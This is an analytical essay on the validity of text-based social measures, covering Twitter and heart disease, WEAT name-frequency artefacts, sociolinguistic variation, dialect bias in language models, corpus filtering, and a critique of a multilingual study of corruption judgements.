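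Nick Brown and James Coyne challenged the study in a 2018 critique, which the journal PeerJ published with its referees' reports, including one signed by Eichstaedt. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, the Twitter model's predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with mortality in counties left out of its training data, so they explained about 17% of the variation. Another referee noted that the model's advantage over the conventional risk factors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

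Brown and Coyne listed many sources of error, including unrepresentative Twitter users and unreliable death certificates. Doctors rarely confirm a cause of death by autopsy, so recorded rates partly reflect local habits in filling out the certificates. Eichstaedt replied that such errors should make it harder to predict deaths in unseen counties, yet the model had succeeded despite them. This is a good answer for random errors, but if doctors' habits and habits of speech both vary by region, a model can learn the connection and use it successfully in neighbouring counties. This is Galton's problem within a single country. Brown and Coyne found some evidence for it: associations with language were stronger in the northern half of the United States and mostly disappeared in the southern half.

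Brown and Coyne also argued that if tweets reveal a county's psychological state, they should predict suicide at least as well as heart disease. However, counties with higher suicide rates had fewer angry tweets and more tweets about nature and romantic love. Eichstaedt's team responded that suicide is unusually common in rural areas and at high elevations. Earlier research had found correlations of about 0.5 between elevation and suicide. When the team controlled for elevation and rural population, most of the associations between language and suicide vanished, while those with heart disease remained. The number of days on which residents reported poor mental health had the same pattern of associations with language as heart disease did. PeerJ's editor found the evidence for heart disease stronger than the evidence for suicide, and accepted the critique only after Brown and Coyne had changed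 its title and main conclusion.

Eichstaedt's team later repeated the analysis on a larger and newer set of tweets, and the language model again did better than one based on demographic measures. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but Eichstaedt told Brock that it was still unclear whether the signal was specific to heart disease or reflected something behind most diseases. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because anger is associated with both heart disease and distrust, and positive emotion with the absence of both. Tweets may contain one broad signal of how well a county is doing, which researchers call trust, well-being or cardiac risk depending on the survey they started with.

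### Trust, support and suicide in US states

Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, looked for trust in what people say to one another instead of predicting a questionnaire score. They paid people to label nearly 9,000 sentences, mostly from Reddit, with any of ten dimensions, including trust, support, knowledge and conflict, and then trained a separate classifier for each dimension. Given a sentence that expressed trust and one that did not, the trust classifier ranked them correctly 77% of the time. The support classifier ranked such pairs for support correctly 83% of the time.

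Choi and colleagues applied the classifiers to about 160 million Reddit messages from 2017. To find out where users lived, they selected people who had posted at least five times in a forum about an American city or state, and excluded anyone who had posted in such forums for several states. This left nearly a million users. For each of the 50 states, they calculated the share of messages that expressed each dimension.

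States with higher suicide rates had less language of trust (coefficient −0.77) and more language of support (1.10), in a model that also included the other dimensions and population density. Choi and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that people with suicidal thoughts tend to distrust others and look for support online. The full model explained 71% of the variation between states, 25 percentage points more than population density alone.

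These coefficients are less informative than they look. The same kinds of words, such as positive and empathetic ones, indicate both trust and support. When two predictors overlap this much, a regression on 50 states can easily give them large coefficients with opposite signs. The support classifier also does not distinguish offering help from acknowledging it. The model does not control for elevation, which helped account for the county-level associations between Twitter language and suicide. Choi and colleagues did not report how well the model predicts states it was not fitted to, so the 71% may be too high.

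The study also measures a different kind of trust. Its labels refer to relying on a particular person's actions or judgement, which someone can do while believing that most strangers are dishonest. It is therefore unclear whether a state that scores high on one measure would score high on the other.

### A measure of prejudice that reflected name frequency

The main doubt about these studies is whether a real signal measures what the researchers say it does. Van Loon and colleagues documented a clearer failure, in which a text measure of prejudice correlated with surveys for reasons unrelated to what people wrote about Black Americans. They applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas, using the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. A higher score means that European American names are closer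 to pleasant words than African American names are.

Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch. Van Loon and colleagues therefore trained one model on a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then continued training a copy of it on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times and averaged the scores. They compared the result with five measures of racial animus, which are the columns of this table. Each row uses different controls. The numbers are standardized coefficients, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant (p < 0.05):

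| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

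Without controls, all five correlations were significant, but three had the wrong sign. Areas with more "prejudiced" text had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. All five correlations remained significant after standard controls for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. A researcher who had tested only the other two measures, implicit and explicit bias, could have published what looked like a robust validation.

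None of the five associations is significant after controlling for the share of name mentions in an area's tweets that are distinctively Black names (last row). Name frequency affects the test because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare words therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, however people use them. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas with few Black residents, so the test registers prejudice there.

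A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a name's association with pleasant words depends on writers' attitudes, a, and on the name's frequency, f, so that its score is a + k log₂ f. The difference between White and Black names is then

(a_White − a_Black) + k log₂ (f_White / f_Black)

When writers in two cities feel equally warmly towards both groups, the first term is zero for each city. If White names are twice as frequent as Black names in one city and 16 times as frequent in the other, the scores are k and 4k. The second city appears four times as prejudiced because of its demographics alone.

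The demographics may also explain why some correlations are positive and others negative. The average IAT score covers everyone in an area who took the test. Black participants tend to show less bias against Black people, so averages will tend to be higher where few Black people live, which is also where the WEAT scores are inflated. The questions on affirmative action and racial resentment measure the attitudes of white Americans, who may express more hostility where more Black people live. WEAT scores would then correlate positively with IAT scores and negatively with the other two measures, even if the text contained no information about attitudes.

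Van Loon and colleagues call the measured prejudice a complete methodological artefact, though the table alone doesn't quite prove this. With 214 areas, a true association of 0.10 could easily fail to reach significance, and the coefficient for segregation is no smaller with the control for names than with the standard controls. Prejudice might also influence how often people mention Black names, in which case the control would remove some of the prejudice the researchers want to measure. But the wrong signs are hard to explain if the scores reflect prejudice, and the known effect of frequency accounts for them.

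The same problem occurs outside Twitter. Van Loon and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that measured bias against minority names was highly correlated with how rare the names were. Frequency may therefore have contributed to the large effects that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for names in web text. It may also partly explain why Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings reflect beliefs about race poorly. Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the frequency of the chosen words or using embeddings designed to ignore it.

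### Checks for a text measure

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that failures like this are to be expected whenever researchers treat a distance in an embedding as a social concept. Suppose that each text's vector had one part, c, for the concept of interest and another, z, for everything else, such as topic, style and length. The squared distance between texts i and j would then be

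|e_i − e_j|² = |c_i − c_j|² + |z_i − z_j|²

A large distance could come from either c or z, and real embeddings are even harder to interpret because they don't keep the two separate. Li and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, rotating a model's internal space can mix c with z without changing how well the model explains the text. As with the city maps that fitted equally well when flipped, locating the concept requires information from outside the text.

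They propose several checks. First, a measure should be stable, so a defensible change of embedding model or text processing should barely alter its scores. It should also have *convergent validity*, which means agreeing with an independent measure of the same concept. The Facebook model passed this check for individuals, but the county scores have not been tested this way, because they were compared with well-being, which is a different concept from trust.

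*Discriminant validity* requires that the score not simply stand in for something else. Researchers can test this by predicting the score from possible confounders, such as topic, income or word frequency. If they succeed almost perfectly, the score adds little. *Incremental validity* asks whether the score still helps to predict an external measure of the concept, L, once those confounders, Z, are in the model:

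L = α + β × score + δ₁Z₁ + δ₂Z₂ + …

If the measure works, β should be clearly different from zero and in the expected direction, and predictions for new cases should improve. In the study of prejudice, β was significant for all five measures with the standard controls, but for none when the model controlled for name frequency. The check is therefore reliable only if the model includes the important confounders, and van Loon and colleagues identified name frequency as one because they knew how embeddings behave.

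Li and colleagues tried some of the checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well. Topic alone predicted 78% of the variation in the score, which they treat as a warning sign. Still, adding the score to topic and style helped identify grateful comments. The 78% is hard to interpret because their topic variables are based on words, and a variable that picks up "thanks" measures gratitude itself. Similarly, controlling a trust score for every word related to anger might remove part of what distinguishes distrustful people.

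Another check is to test the score against an outcome that the concept should not predict. If a county's trust score predicted its elevation as well as it predicts life satisfaction, for example, geography would be a likely explanation for both correlations.

Few researchers report such evidence. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed text-based measures of social concepts. Eleven fully established reliability, but only one fully established convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity. These counts cover only what the papers reported, and rating a check as full or partial requires judgement.

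Some of the missing evidence on county trust would be fairly easy to collect. Surveys have found large differences in trust between American states, so researchers could average the county scores by state and compare the averages with the survey results. But fifty states are too few to separate trust from income, education and region with much confidence. Separating them would require a trust survey with a few hundred respondents in each of several hundred counties. Giorgi and colleagues set a similar minimum for the Gallup data, of 200 or 300 respondents per county.

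## Who writes, and how: evidence from sociolinguistics

A county's trust score may be wrong because its residents swear more than equally trusting people elsewhere. Sociolinguists have measured such differences in how people express themselves since the 1960s. Two people may say the same thing in different ways, and the difference often depends on their place in society.

### The r in "fourth floor"

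In November 1962, the linguist William Labov asked employees in three Manhattan department stores for directions to goods on the fourth floor. New Yorkers often left out the r in both words of the answer, "fourth floor". Labov then said "Excuse me?", heard a more careful repetition, and noted the pronunciation once he was out of sight. *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* (1972) reports that 62% of employees at Saks, the most prestigious store, pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at S. Klein, the cheapest.

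Everyone was answering the same question, so the topic can't explain the difference between the stores. Employees at Macy's and Klein also pronounced the r in "floor" more often when they repeated themselves more carefully. The share who pronounced it rose from 44% to 61% at Macy's and from 8% to 18% at Klein, but stayed at about 63% at Saks. Part of the gap between the stores came from whom they hired. Black employees made up 3% of the sample at Saks and 25% at Klein, where they used the r less than their white colleagues.

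Labov's larger study, *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (1966), covered a sample of residents of the Lower East Side. He grouped 81 adults who had grown up in the city by occupation, education and income, and recorded them in increasingly formal situations. The table gives the percentage of r's they pronounced:

| Situation | Lower class | Working class | Middle class |
|---|---|---|---|
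| Casual speech | 2.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Careful speech | 10.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Reading a text aloud | 14.5 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| Reading a list of words | 23.5 | 35.0 | 55.5 |

In every situation, higher classes used more r's, and every class used more of them in more formal situations. Working-class New Yorkers speaking carefully and middle-class New Yorkers chatting casually both scored 12.5, so nobody could infer a speaker's class from that score without knowing the situation. The same problem arises when a researcher compares one country's newspapers with another's forum posts.

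The social meaning of a feature can also change. Labov's data on age suggested that the r was spreading, and other linguists repeated the department-store study in 1986 and 2009 to follow the change, according to Guy's *Saks vs. Macys*. A formula for inferring class from the r, based on data from 1962, would need new data today.

### Grammar and income on Twitter

Similar patterns appear in digital text. In *Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018), Levy Abitbol, Karsai and colleagues searched 170 million French tweets for two features of grammar that have little to do with topic. One is the "ne" in negations such as "je ne fume pas" ("I do not smoke"), which standard written French keeps but speakers often drop. The other is the silent plural ending, -s or -x, which writers tend to forget. The researchers estimated where 110,369 users lived and assigned each user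 the average income of residents of the surrounding 200-metre square.

Users in richer places wrote more standard French on average. Income explained 19% of the variation in negation and 59% of the variation in plurals. But these figures are for averages within 20 to 50 income groups, and individuals vary so much that the relationship is hard to see at that level. We can therefore infer little about one writer from a missing "ne", even if the average over thousands of writers helps show which of two districts is richer.

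Louf, Ramasco and colleagues (2023), in *When Dialects Collide*, ran tweets from England and Wales through a grammar checker. People in richer areas tended to break fewer rules of standard grammar (r = −0.25 across 4,879 small areas). But the correlation was −0.49 in Bristol and only −0.08 in Sheffield, so income accounted for 24% of the variation in Bristol and less than 1% in Sheffield.

Louf and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much social classes mix. They used the locations of tweets to measure how often people from richer and poorer areas visited the same places. Where classes mixed more, grammar depended less on income. This pattern rests on only eight cities, but a simulation shows how it could arise. In the simulation, people may adopt the speech of those they meet. Someone from the class that prefers non-standard speech switches to the standard, after meeting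 a person who uses it, with probability

s × (1 − q)

where s is the prestige of the standard and q is the class's attachment to its own way of speaking. If s is 0.6, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.12. Attachment keeps the classes' speech apart, while mixing gives people more chances to adopt each other's.

The variation between cities matters more for measurement than its cause does, because a model trained to estimate income from grammar in Bristol would do badly in Sheffield.

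### Words with local meanings

Communities also give ordinary words different meanings. *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (Del Tredici and Fernández, 2018) compared six Reddit forums, three about football and three about programming, with a sample from Reddit as a whole. The researchers built a word's vector for each forum by adding a part learned from all the text to a part learned from that forum alone. This put all the vectors in one space, where they could be compared directly.

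In the football forums, "box" usually meant the penalty area and "yellow" a yellow card. But topic alone doesn't explain the differences in meaning, because some meanings were specific to one forum. Manchester United supporters used "army" for their fellow fans, while supporters in the other football forums used it in a sense closer to the general one.

To check that the differences were real, Del Tredici and Fernández trained a language model on each forum and then replaced some words' vectors with ones from elsewhere. For the words whose meanings had shifted most in the football forums, vectors from general Reddit increased the model's prediction error about 17 times as much as vectors from another football forum did.

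Association tests usually assume that the words on their lists mean the same thing in every text. But Manchester United supporters, for example, use "Red Army" as a name for themselves. A researcher who measured attitudes to the armed forces by how close "army" lies to pleasant words might wrongly conclude that these supporters view the military unusually favourably. Researchers could catch this mistake by reading a sample of the sentences in which a word occurs, but few studies of hundreds of regions can do that for every word.

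### What language models infer from dialect

Language models learn from text that contains all these signals, and dialect affects what they predict about a writer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the *matched-guise* technique from sociolinguistics. In the original technique, people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

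Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and translations of them into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race. The strength of an adjective's association with the dialect is the average, over all pairs, of

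log [ P(adjective | original tweet) / P(adjective | translation) ]

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.003 after a tweet and 0.002 after its translation, that pair would contribute log(1.5), or about 0.41. A second test, in which the tweets in the two dialects did not match in meaning, gave similar results.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five stereotypes of African Americans in American surveys from 1933 and 1951. The associations were much more positive when the prompt named African Americans. GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it only contained the dialect.

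Dialect also changed the models' decisions. The models associated African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No real court works like this, so the differences between the dialects are more informative than the rates.

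The rarity of Black names inflated the measure of prejudice on Twitter, so the rarity of African American English in training text might also explain these results. Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and text containing random errors to test two related explanations, a general bias against dialects and a general bias against unusual text. They concluded that neither could account for the stereotypes. This makes rarity a less likely explanation, though it could still contribute.

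It is less clear whose beliefs the models reflect. The old surveys asked people about a named group, while the models responded to a dialect, so the match with 1933 does not show that today's web writers hold the views of that year. A survey asking people to judge whoever wrote the same tweets would be a better external measure. Its results might resemble those of earlier experiments. In one, listeners considered a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when he used African American English.

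Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback did little to reduce this prejudice. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that models associated with African Americans as a named group rose in favourability from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had received such training. The adjectives associated with the dialect scored −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain.

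### Tests on newer models

Later studies have found the same prejudice in newer models, but they disagree about whether it still shows when a prompt names the group. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested also gave negative descriptions when asked directly about African Americans.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. This need not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named African Americans as a group, because a model could have learned to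 avoid negative statements about a race without learning to avoid them about a dialect.

Comparing only African American English and standard American English cannot show whether models react to race or to low prestige. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) therefore added two Nigerian varieties: the standard English of schools and offices, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people dismiss as "broken English". They tested how ten models judged tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal.

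Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from identity. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and only two Nigerian speakers checked them, so the test may partly measure how models respond to a machine imitation of Pidgin. The strongest commercial models are also hard to test this way. Hofmann and colleagues often could not get the probabilities they needed from GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access to them.

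Models also have difficulty continuing text in a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in African American English and compared possible continuations. For all six, a standard English continuation was more predictable than one in the dialect. Results were mixed when the models had to choose between the two. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. A researcher who used such models to simulate Black Americans' writing would get text that drifts towards standard English.

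### Who gets into a corpus

A corpus, or collection of texts, is a sample of what people wrote, and some people write far more than others. Survey researchers can at least find out whom they missed. Labov could not interview 73 of the people he had selected, but he reached 33 of them with a shorter interview, mostly by telephone, that was supposedly about television. They showed the same class differences as the rest. Even so, he declined to estimate how often people in the neighbourhood as a whole pronounced their r's, because the response rate varied between groups. He considered his sample good enough for the less demanding task of showing how speech differed between classes.

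Collections of online text usually don't record who is missing from them. Louf and colleagues started with 4.5 million Twitter users in Great Britain and kept 131,402, or 3%. The rest had written too little, lived outside the area studied or in places with too few users, or left no clear evidence of where they lived. The French sample matched the population's distribution well across 22 regions but poorly across 4,055 cantons.

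The gaps are larger for web text as a whole. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and about 0.2% are in Hindi, which has some 600 million speakers. English speakers are also unequally represented. In a 2021 audit of C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found 34 pages hosted in India and fewer than one hosted in Nigeria for every 1,000 hosted in the United States. Some Nigerians use American hosting companies, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

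Developers then filter the pages. C4 excludes every page that contains a word on a banned list. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6% of those in white-aligned English. Abdullah and Orji cite evidence that classifiers that look for toxic language instead of single words rate African American English as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning.

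Other filters try to select good writing. The one OpenAI described for GPT-3 favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and articles shared on Reddit. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not reliably distinguish accurate news sources from inaccurate ones, so the filter was selecting for style and subject more than for truth. *AboutMe* (2024), an audit by Li Lucy and colleagues of web pages on which people describe themselves, found that some quality filters mainly select certain topics, and that programs for detecting English miss some of the English written outside the rich English-speaking countries.

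These choices affect which social facts a model can learn. If a filter removes most of what poor people write about dealing with officials, the remaining text may still discuss bribery, but mainly as journalists and academics see it.

### Models of a variety of language

In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue that every language model is a model of some *variety* of language. They define a variety as a population of texts set apart by who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are one example. A corpus is a sample from a variety, and a model trained on it represents that variety, even if the sample is poor or nobody has identified the variety.

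This is partly true by definition, since any collection of texts belongs to some variety of language, and the paper reports no experiments. But it clarifies what calling a model "a model of Americans" would require. A model trained on filtered web pages represents the people who publish such pages, in the style they use there. To treat it as a model of a community, a researcher needs evidence that those writers resemble the community's other members and that people write on web pages what they would say elsewhere. Even a perfect sample of a community's texts would have reporting bias.

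Grieve and colleagues also propose training models on corpora that represent a society's dialects and registers in proportion. They expect this to reduce stereotypes, because groups that now appear mainly in other people's descriptions would describe themselves. That seems plausible, but text that mocks African American English would remain in the corpus, and a model could still learn from it. Grieve and colleagues accept that a balanced corpus would contain racist views, because some people write them. They suggest giving more weight to groups whose views a society wants to encourage. The resulting model might behave better, but it would be a less accurate record of what people in that society write.

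### Separating writers from beliefs

A simple formula shows how the choice of writers can create a false difference between communities. The rate at which a corpus mentions something is the sum, over all groups of writers, of

group's share of the text × rate of mentions in that group's text

Suppose that in two communities, shopkeepers mention bribes in 20 of every 1,000 posts and civil servants in 5. If shopkeepers write 80% of the posts in the first community and civil servants write the rest, its overall rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 per 1,000. If shopkeepers write 20% of the posts in the second, its rate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. The first community appears about twice as corrupt, although each group mentions bribes at the same rate in both.

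Researchers who know each writer's occupation can correct for this by weighting the groups equally, which gives a rate of 12.5 in both communities. But they often have to guess the occupation from the text, and the guess may depend on the same words they are measuring. Weighting also assumes that shopkeepers who post resemble those who don't, and it cannot represent a group that writes nothing.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Levy Abitbol and colleagues found that French tweets were more standard by day than at night, and that people who tweeted at night came from poorer areas on average. Over the hours of the week, the use of standard plurals correlated at 0.70 with the average income of active users. They concluded that the grammar changed largely because different people were tweeting, rather than because people relaxed their grammar in the evening.

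Two daily cycles can easily correlate by coincidence, so a stronger test would compare the same users' tweets by day and by night. Studies of beliefs can use this design too. If a country's online text expresses more trust over five years, researchers can check whether the people who were already writing at the start also express more trust. If they don't, the more likely explanation is that different people are now writing.

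## Corruption, institutions and trust in multilingual models

A writer's dialect changes what a language model predicts about that writer. The language of a question might similarly change how a model judges a bribe, if people who write in that language have long had to pay bribes. This could only happen if institutions affect people's own conduct or judgement. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from a die-rolling game.

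### Rule-breaking and honesty in people

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. Honest reports would average 2.5 units. The average would be 3.47 if everyone reported the higher-paying of their two rolls, and 5 if everyone lied as much as possible.

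Gächter and Schulz compared the reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments. Students claimed 3.17 units on average in countries with little rule-breaking and 3.53 in countries with a lot. The difference is clear in a sample of this size, but it is less than a quarter of the standard deviation among individual students.

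Liars have no reason to claim a 6, so multiplying the share of 6s by six estimates the share of students who were completely honest. This estimate ranged from 4% to 87% across countries and was lower where rule-breaking was more common. The share who lied as much as possible was unrelated to the index. Widespread rule-breaking therefore seems to be associated more with bending rules than with outright cheating. If it also affects what people write, researchers should expect to find more excuses for small violations, but not necessarily more approval of theft.

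Siol, Dorrough and colleagues (2026), in *Country Perceptions Shape Transnational Bribery and its Deterrence*, studied what people expect of officials. In their game, a citizen who needs a licence can bribe an official. A successful bribe benefits both players at the expense of a climate charity, but if the bribe is discovered, both lose everything. The 4,081 participants, from 20 countries, each decided for each of those countries whether to bribe an official from there, and 83% varied their decision with the official's nationality.

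The researchers also measured how corrupt each country had looked in about 4,000 news and social media sources since 2008. Participants offered more bribes to officials from countries that looked more corrupt in this coverage, and they thought bribes there were less likely to be discovered. Coverage over many years predicted these choices better than coverage from the previous six months.

This is good evidence that text contains a country's reputation, but it may contain nothing more. Siol and colleagues note that earlier research found people's expectations about bribery in other countries to be widely shared and often wrong. Their sources were also entirely in English until 2020, so the coverage of Turkey or Mexico came mostly from outsiders. This evidence doesn't settle whether the Turkish language itself carries traces of how Turkish officials behave.

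### Nine languages and six models

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested that question most directly. The hypothesis builds on the economist Douglass North's argument that people develop informal rules where formal ones work badly. If officials steal most of the tax revenue, for example, many people may consider tax evasion reasonable. If they write about it that way for generations, a model might learn to judge evasion more leniently in their language than in Danish.

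The experiment covered nine languages, each with a score on the Corruption Perceptions Index: Danish (89), Japanese (73), English (65), Chinese (42), Swahili (41), Hindi (38), Thai (35), Indonesian (34) and Bengali (23). Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, read short stories in each language and rated how acceptable the main character's decision was on a scale from 1 to 5. In some stories, people paid officials, defied a government, reported an employer, favoured relatives or evaded tax. Control stories involved private matters, such as lying to a friend or taking too much of an inheritance.

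Powdthavee ran two studies and registered the hypotheses for both before collecting data. The stories in Study 1, which collected 48,128 ratings, described the institutional problems openly. Powdthavee measured the divergence between languages as the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings for each story. It averaged 0.188 for the institutional stories and 0.200 for the controls, so the models' ratings varied across languages no more for bribes than for private lies. The results supported none of Study 1's hypotheses.

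Powdthavee suspected that post-training had hidden a real effect. Developers train models to disapprove of corruption, so a model that recognizes the subject may give the same answer in every language. Study 2 therefore added ambiguous versions of the stories. In one explicit story, a tradesperson underreports income in a country where officials routinely misappropriate taxes. In the ambiguous version, some public services work well, others don't, and it is unclear how the government uses tax money.

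The ambiguous stories diverged more across languages than the controls did (d = 1.11, p = .007). But the difference between ambiguous and explicit stories, which was Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, was not statistically significant (p = .086).

### The Mantel test

If languages carry institutional experience, the largest disagreements should be between languages whose countries have the most different institutions. Powdthavee standardized three scores for each language, for corruption (c), rule of law (l) and press freedom (f), and calculated the distance between languages i and j:

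D(i, j) = √[ (c_i − c_j)² + (l_i − l_j)² + (f_i − f_j)² ]

The moral difference between two languages was the average absolute difference between their ratings. Nine languages form 36 pairs, each with an institutional distance and a moral difference to correlate. An ordinary significance test would treat these pairs as independent, but each language belongs to eight of them, so unusual ratings in Hindi, for example, would affect eight of the moral differences.

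The *Mantel test* handles this by shuffling languages instead of pairs. It assigns each language's ratings to a randomly chosen language's institutions, so that the Danish ratings might go with the Bengali scores, and then recalculates the correlation. Powdthavee repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one. The table gives the real correlations, with p-values for the ambiguous stories:

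| Stories | All nine languages | Without Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, explicit | 0.376 | not reported |
| Study 2, ambiguous | 0.158 (p = .206) | 0.517 (p = .033) |
| Study 2, explicit | −0.277 | −0.243 |
| Study 2, control | −0.050 | −0.118 |

With all nine languages, about a fifth of the random shuffles produced a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The relationship became significant (p = .033) only when Powdthavee removed Chinese after seeing the results. There are nine ways to drop one language from nine, and dropping whichever fits worst will raise the correlation even in random data. Multiplying the p-value by nine to correct for this gives about .30. That correction is too strict because the nine reduced samples overlap heavily, but .033 is certainly too low. Powdthavee describes the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for future studies to test.

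Some of the supporting statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. Powdthavee reports a Bayes factor of 29.6 for the eight-language correlation, meaning that the data are about 30 times as likely if the relationship exists as if it doesn't. The approximation behind this figure is

BF = 2 / [ √n × (1 − r²)^(n/2) ]

With r = 0.517, the calculation gives about 29 if n is 28, the number of pairs. It therefore treats the pairs as independent, a mistake the Mantel test is designed to avoid. The test of whether the correlation was higher for ambiguous than for explicit stories (p = .036 with all nine languages) has the same problem, because its standard error assumes that the 36 pairs are independent.

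The Mantel test can find false relationships too often when both variables vary smoothly across a map. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated unrelated pairs of such variables. With 50 locations and strong spatial patterns, the test found a relationship in 25% to 40% of cases, when its 5% threshold should have kept this to 5%. The test shuffles one variable, which breaks up its spatial pattern, so it compares the real data with maps much more disordered than real ones. Adding geographic distance as a control hardly helped.

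Related and neighbouring languages tend to show similar patterns, so they are not independent data points. This is known as Galton's problem. It may be less serious with eight languages, since the error rate in the simulations was lower with fewer locations, but it makes a borderline p-value even less convincing.

The table's explicit rows show the instability most clearly. Both studies used stories that described institutional problems openly, with the same nine languages and nearly the same design, yet the correlation was 0.376 in Study 1 and −0.277 in Study 2. That gap is larger than the one between ambiguous and explicit stories that Powdthavee wants to explain. The theory that explicit wording suppresses the effect is also hard to reconcile with Study 1, where explicit stories produced a higher correlation than ambiguous stories did in Study 2.

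Even a robust correlation would not show whether models are more lenient or stricter about bribery in the languages of corrupt countries, because the distances have no sign. Some of the ratings fit the expectation that models are more lenient in those languages. For payments to officials, models were stricter in Danish and Japanese and more lenient in Hindi and Bengali. But on institutional matters, models were consistently most permissive in Hindi, although three of the other languages had worse corruption scores. In Thai, the models were fairly permissive about ambiguous stories and much stricter about explicit ones, a reversal that did not occur in any other language.

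### What translation could explain

GPT-4o produced most of the translations, and it was also one of the six models that rated them. If it translated a term with a word closer to "fee" in one language and closer to "bribe" in another, the ratings would differ even if speakers of the two languages held identical views.

Study 2 was especially vulnerable to this problem because its ambiguous stories had one translation per language, while explicit and control stories had two. Averaging over two translations cancels some of the quirks of wording. If those quirks were independent and caused all of the divergence, a story with one translation would diverge √2 times as much as a story with two, or 41% more. The published per-story divergences average 0.180 for the ambiguous stories and 0.148 for the explicit ones, a difference of 22%. Translation could therefore explain the whole difference, even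 if a story's two translations shared some quirks.

The controls in Study 2 diverged less than either kind of institutional story, but this is weak evidence that institutional stories are special. The controls had averaged 0.200 in Study 1, more than the ambiguous stories did in Study 2. The significant contrast between ambiguous stories and controls therefore depends on a large drop in the controls from Study 1 to Study 2, and the controls have nothing to do with institutions. Powdthavee acknowledges that the sets of stories and the model versions may have differed between the studies.

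The ambiguous wording also gives a model plenty of signs of a bribe. In the ambiguous story about a traffic stop, a police officer still suggests that "a small payment" would settle the matter. The explicit version says "small cash payment", and neither uses the word "bribe". The ambiguous version mainly changes how likely the driver is to get a fair hearing. If models judge the same payment differently after such a change, they may be responding to the driver's options, and post-training may not have suppressed anything.

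### The Chinese exception

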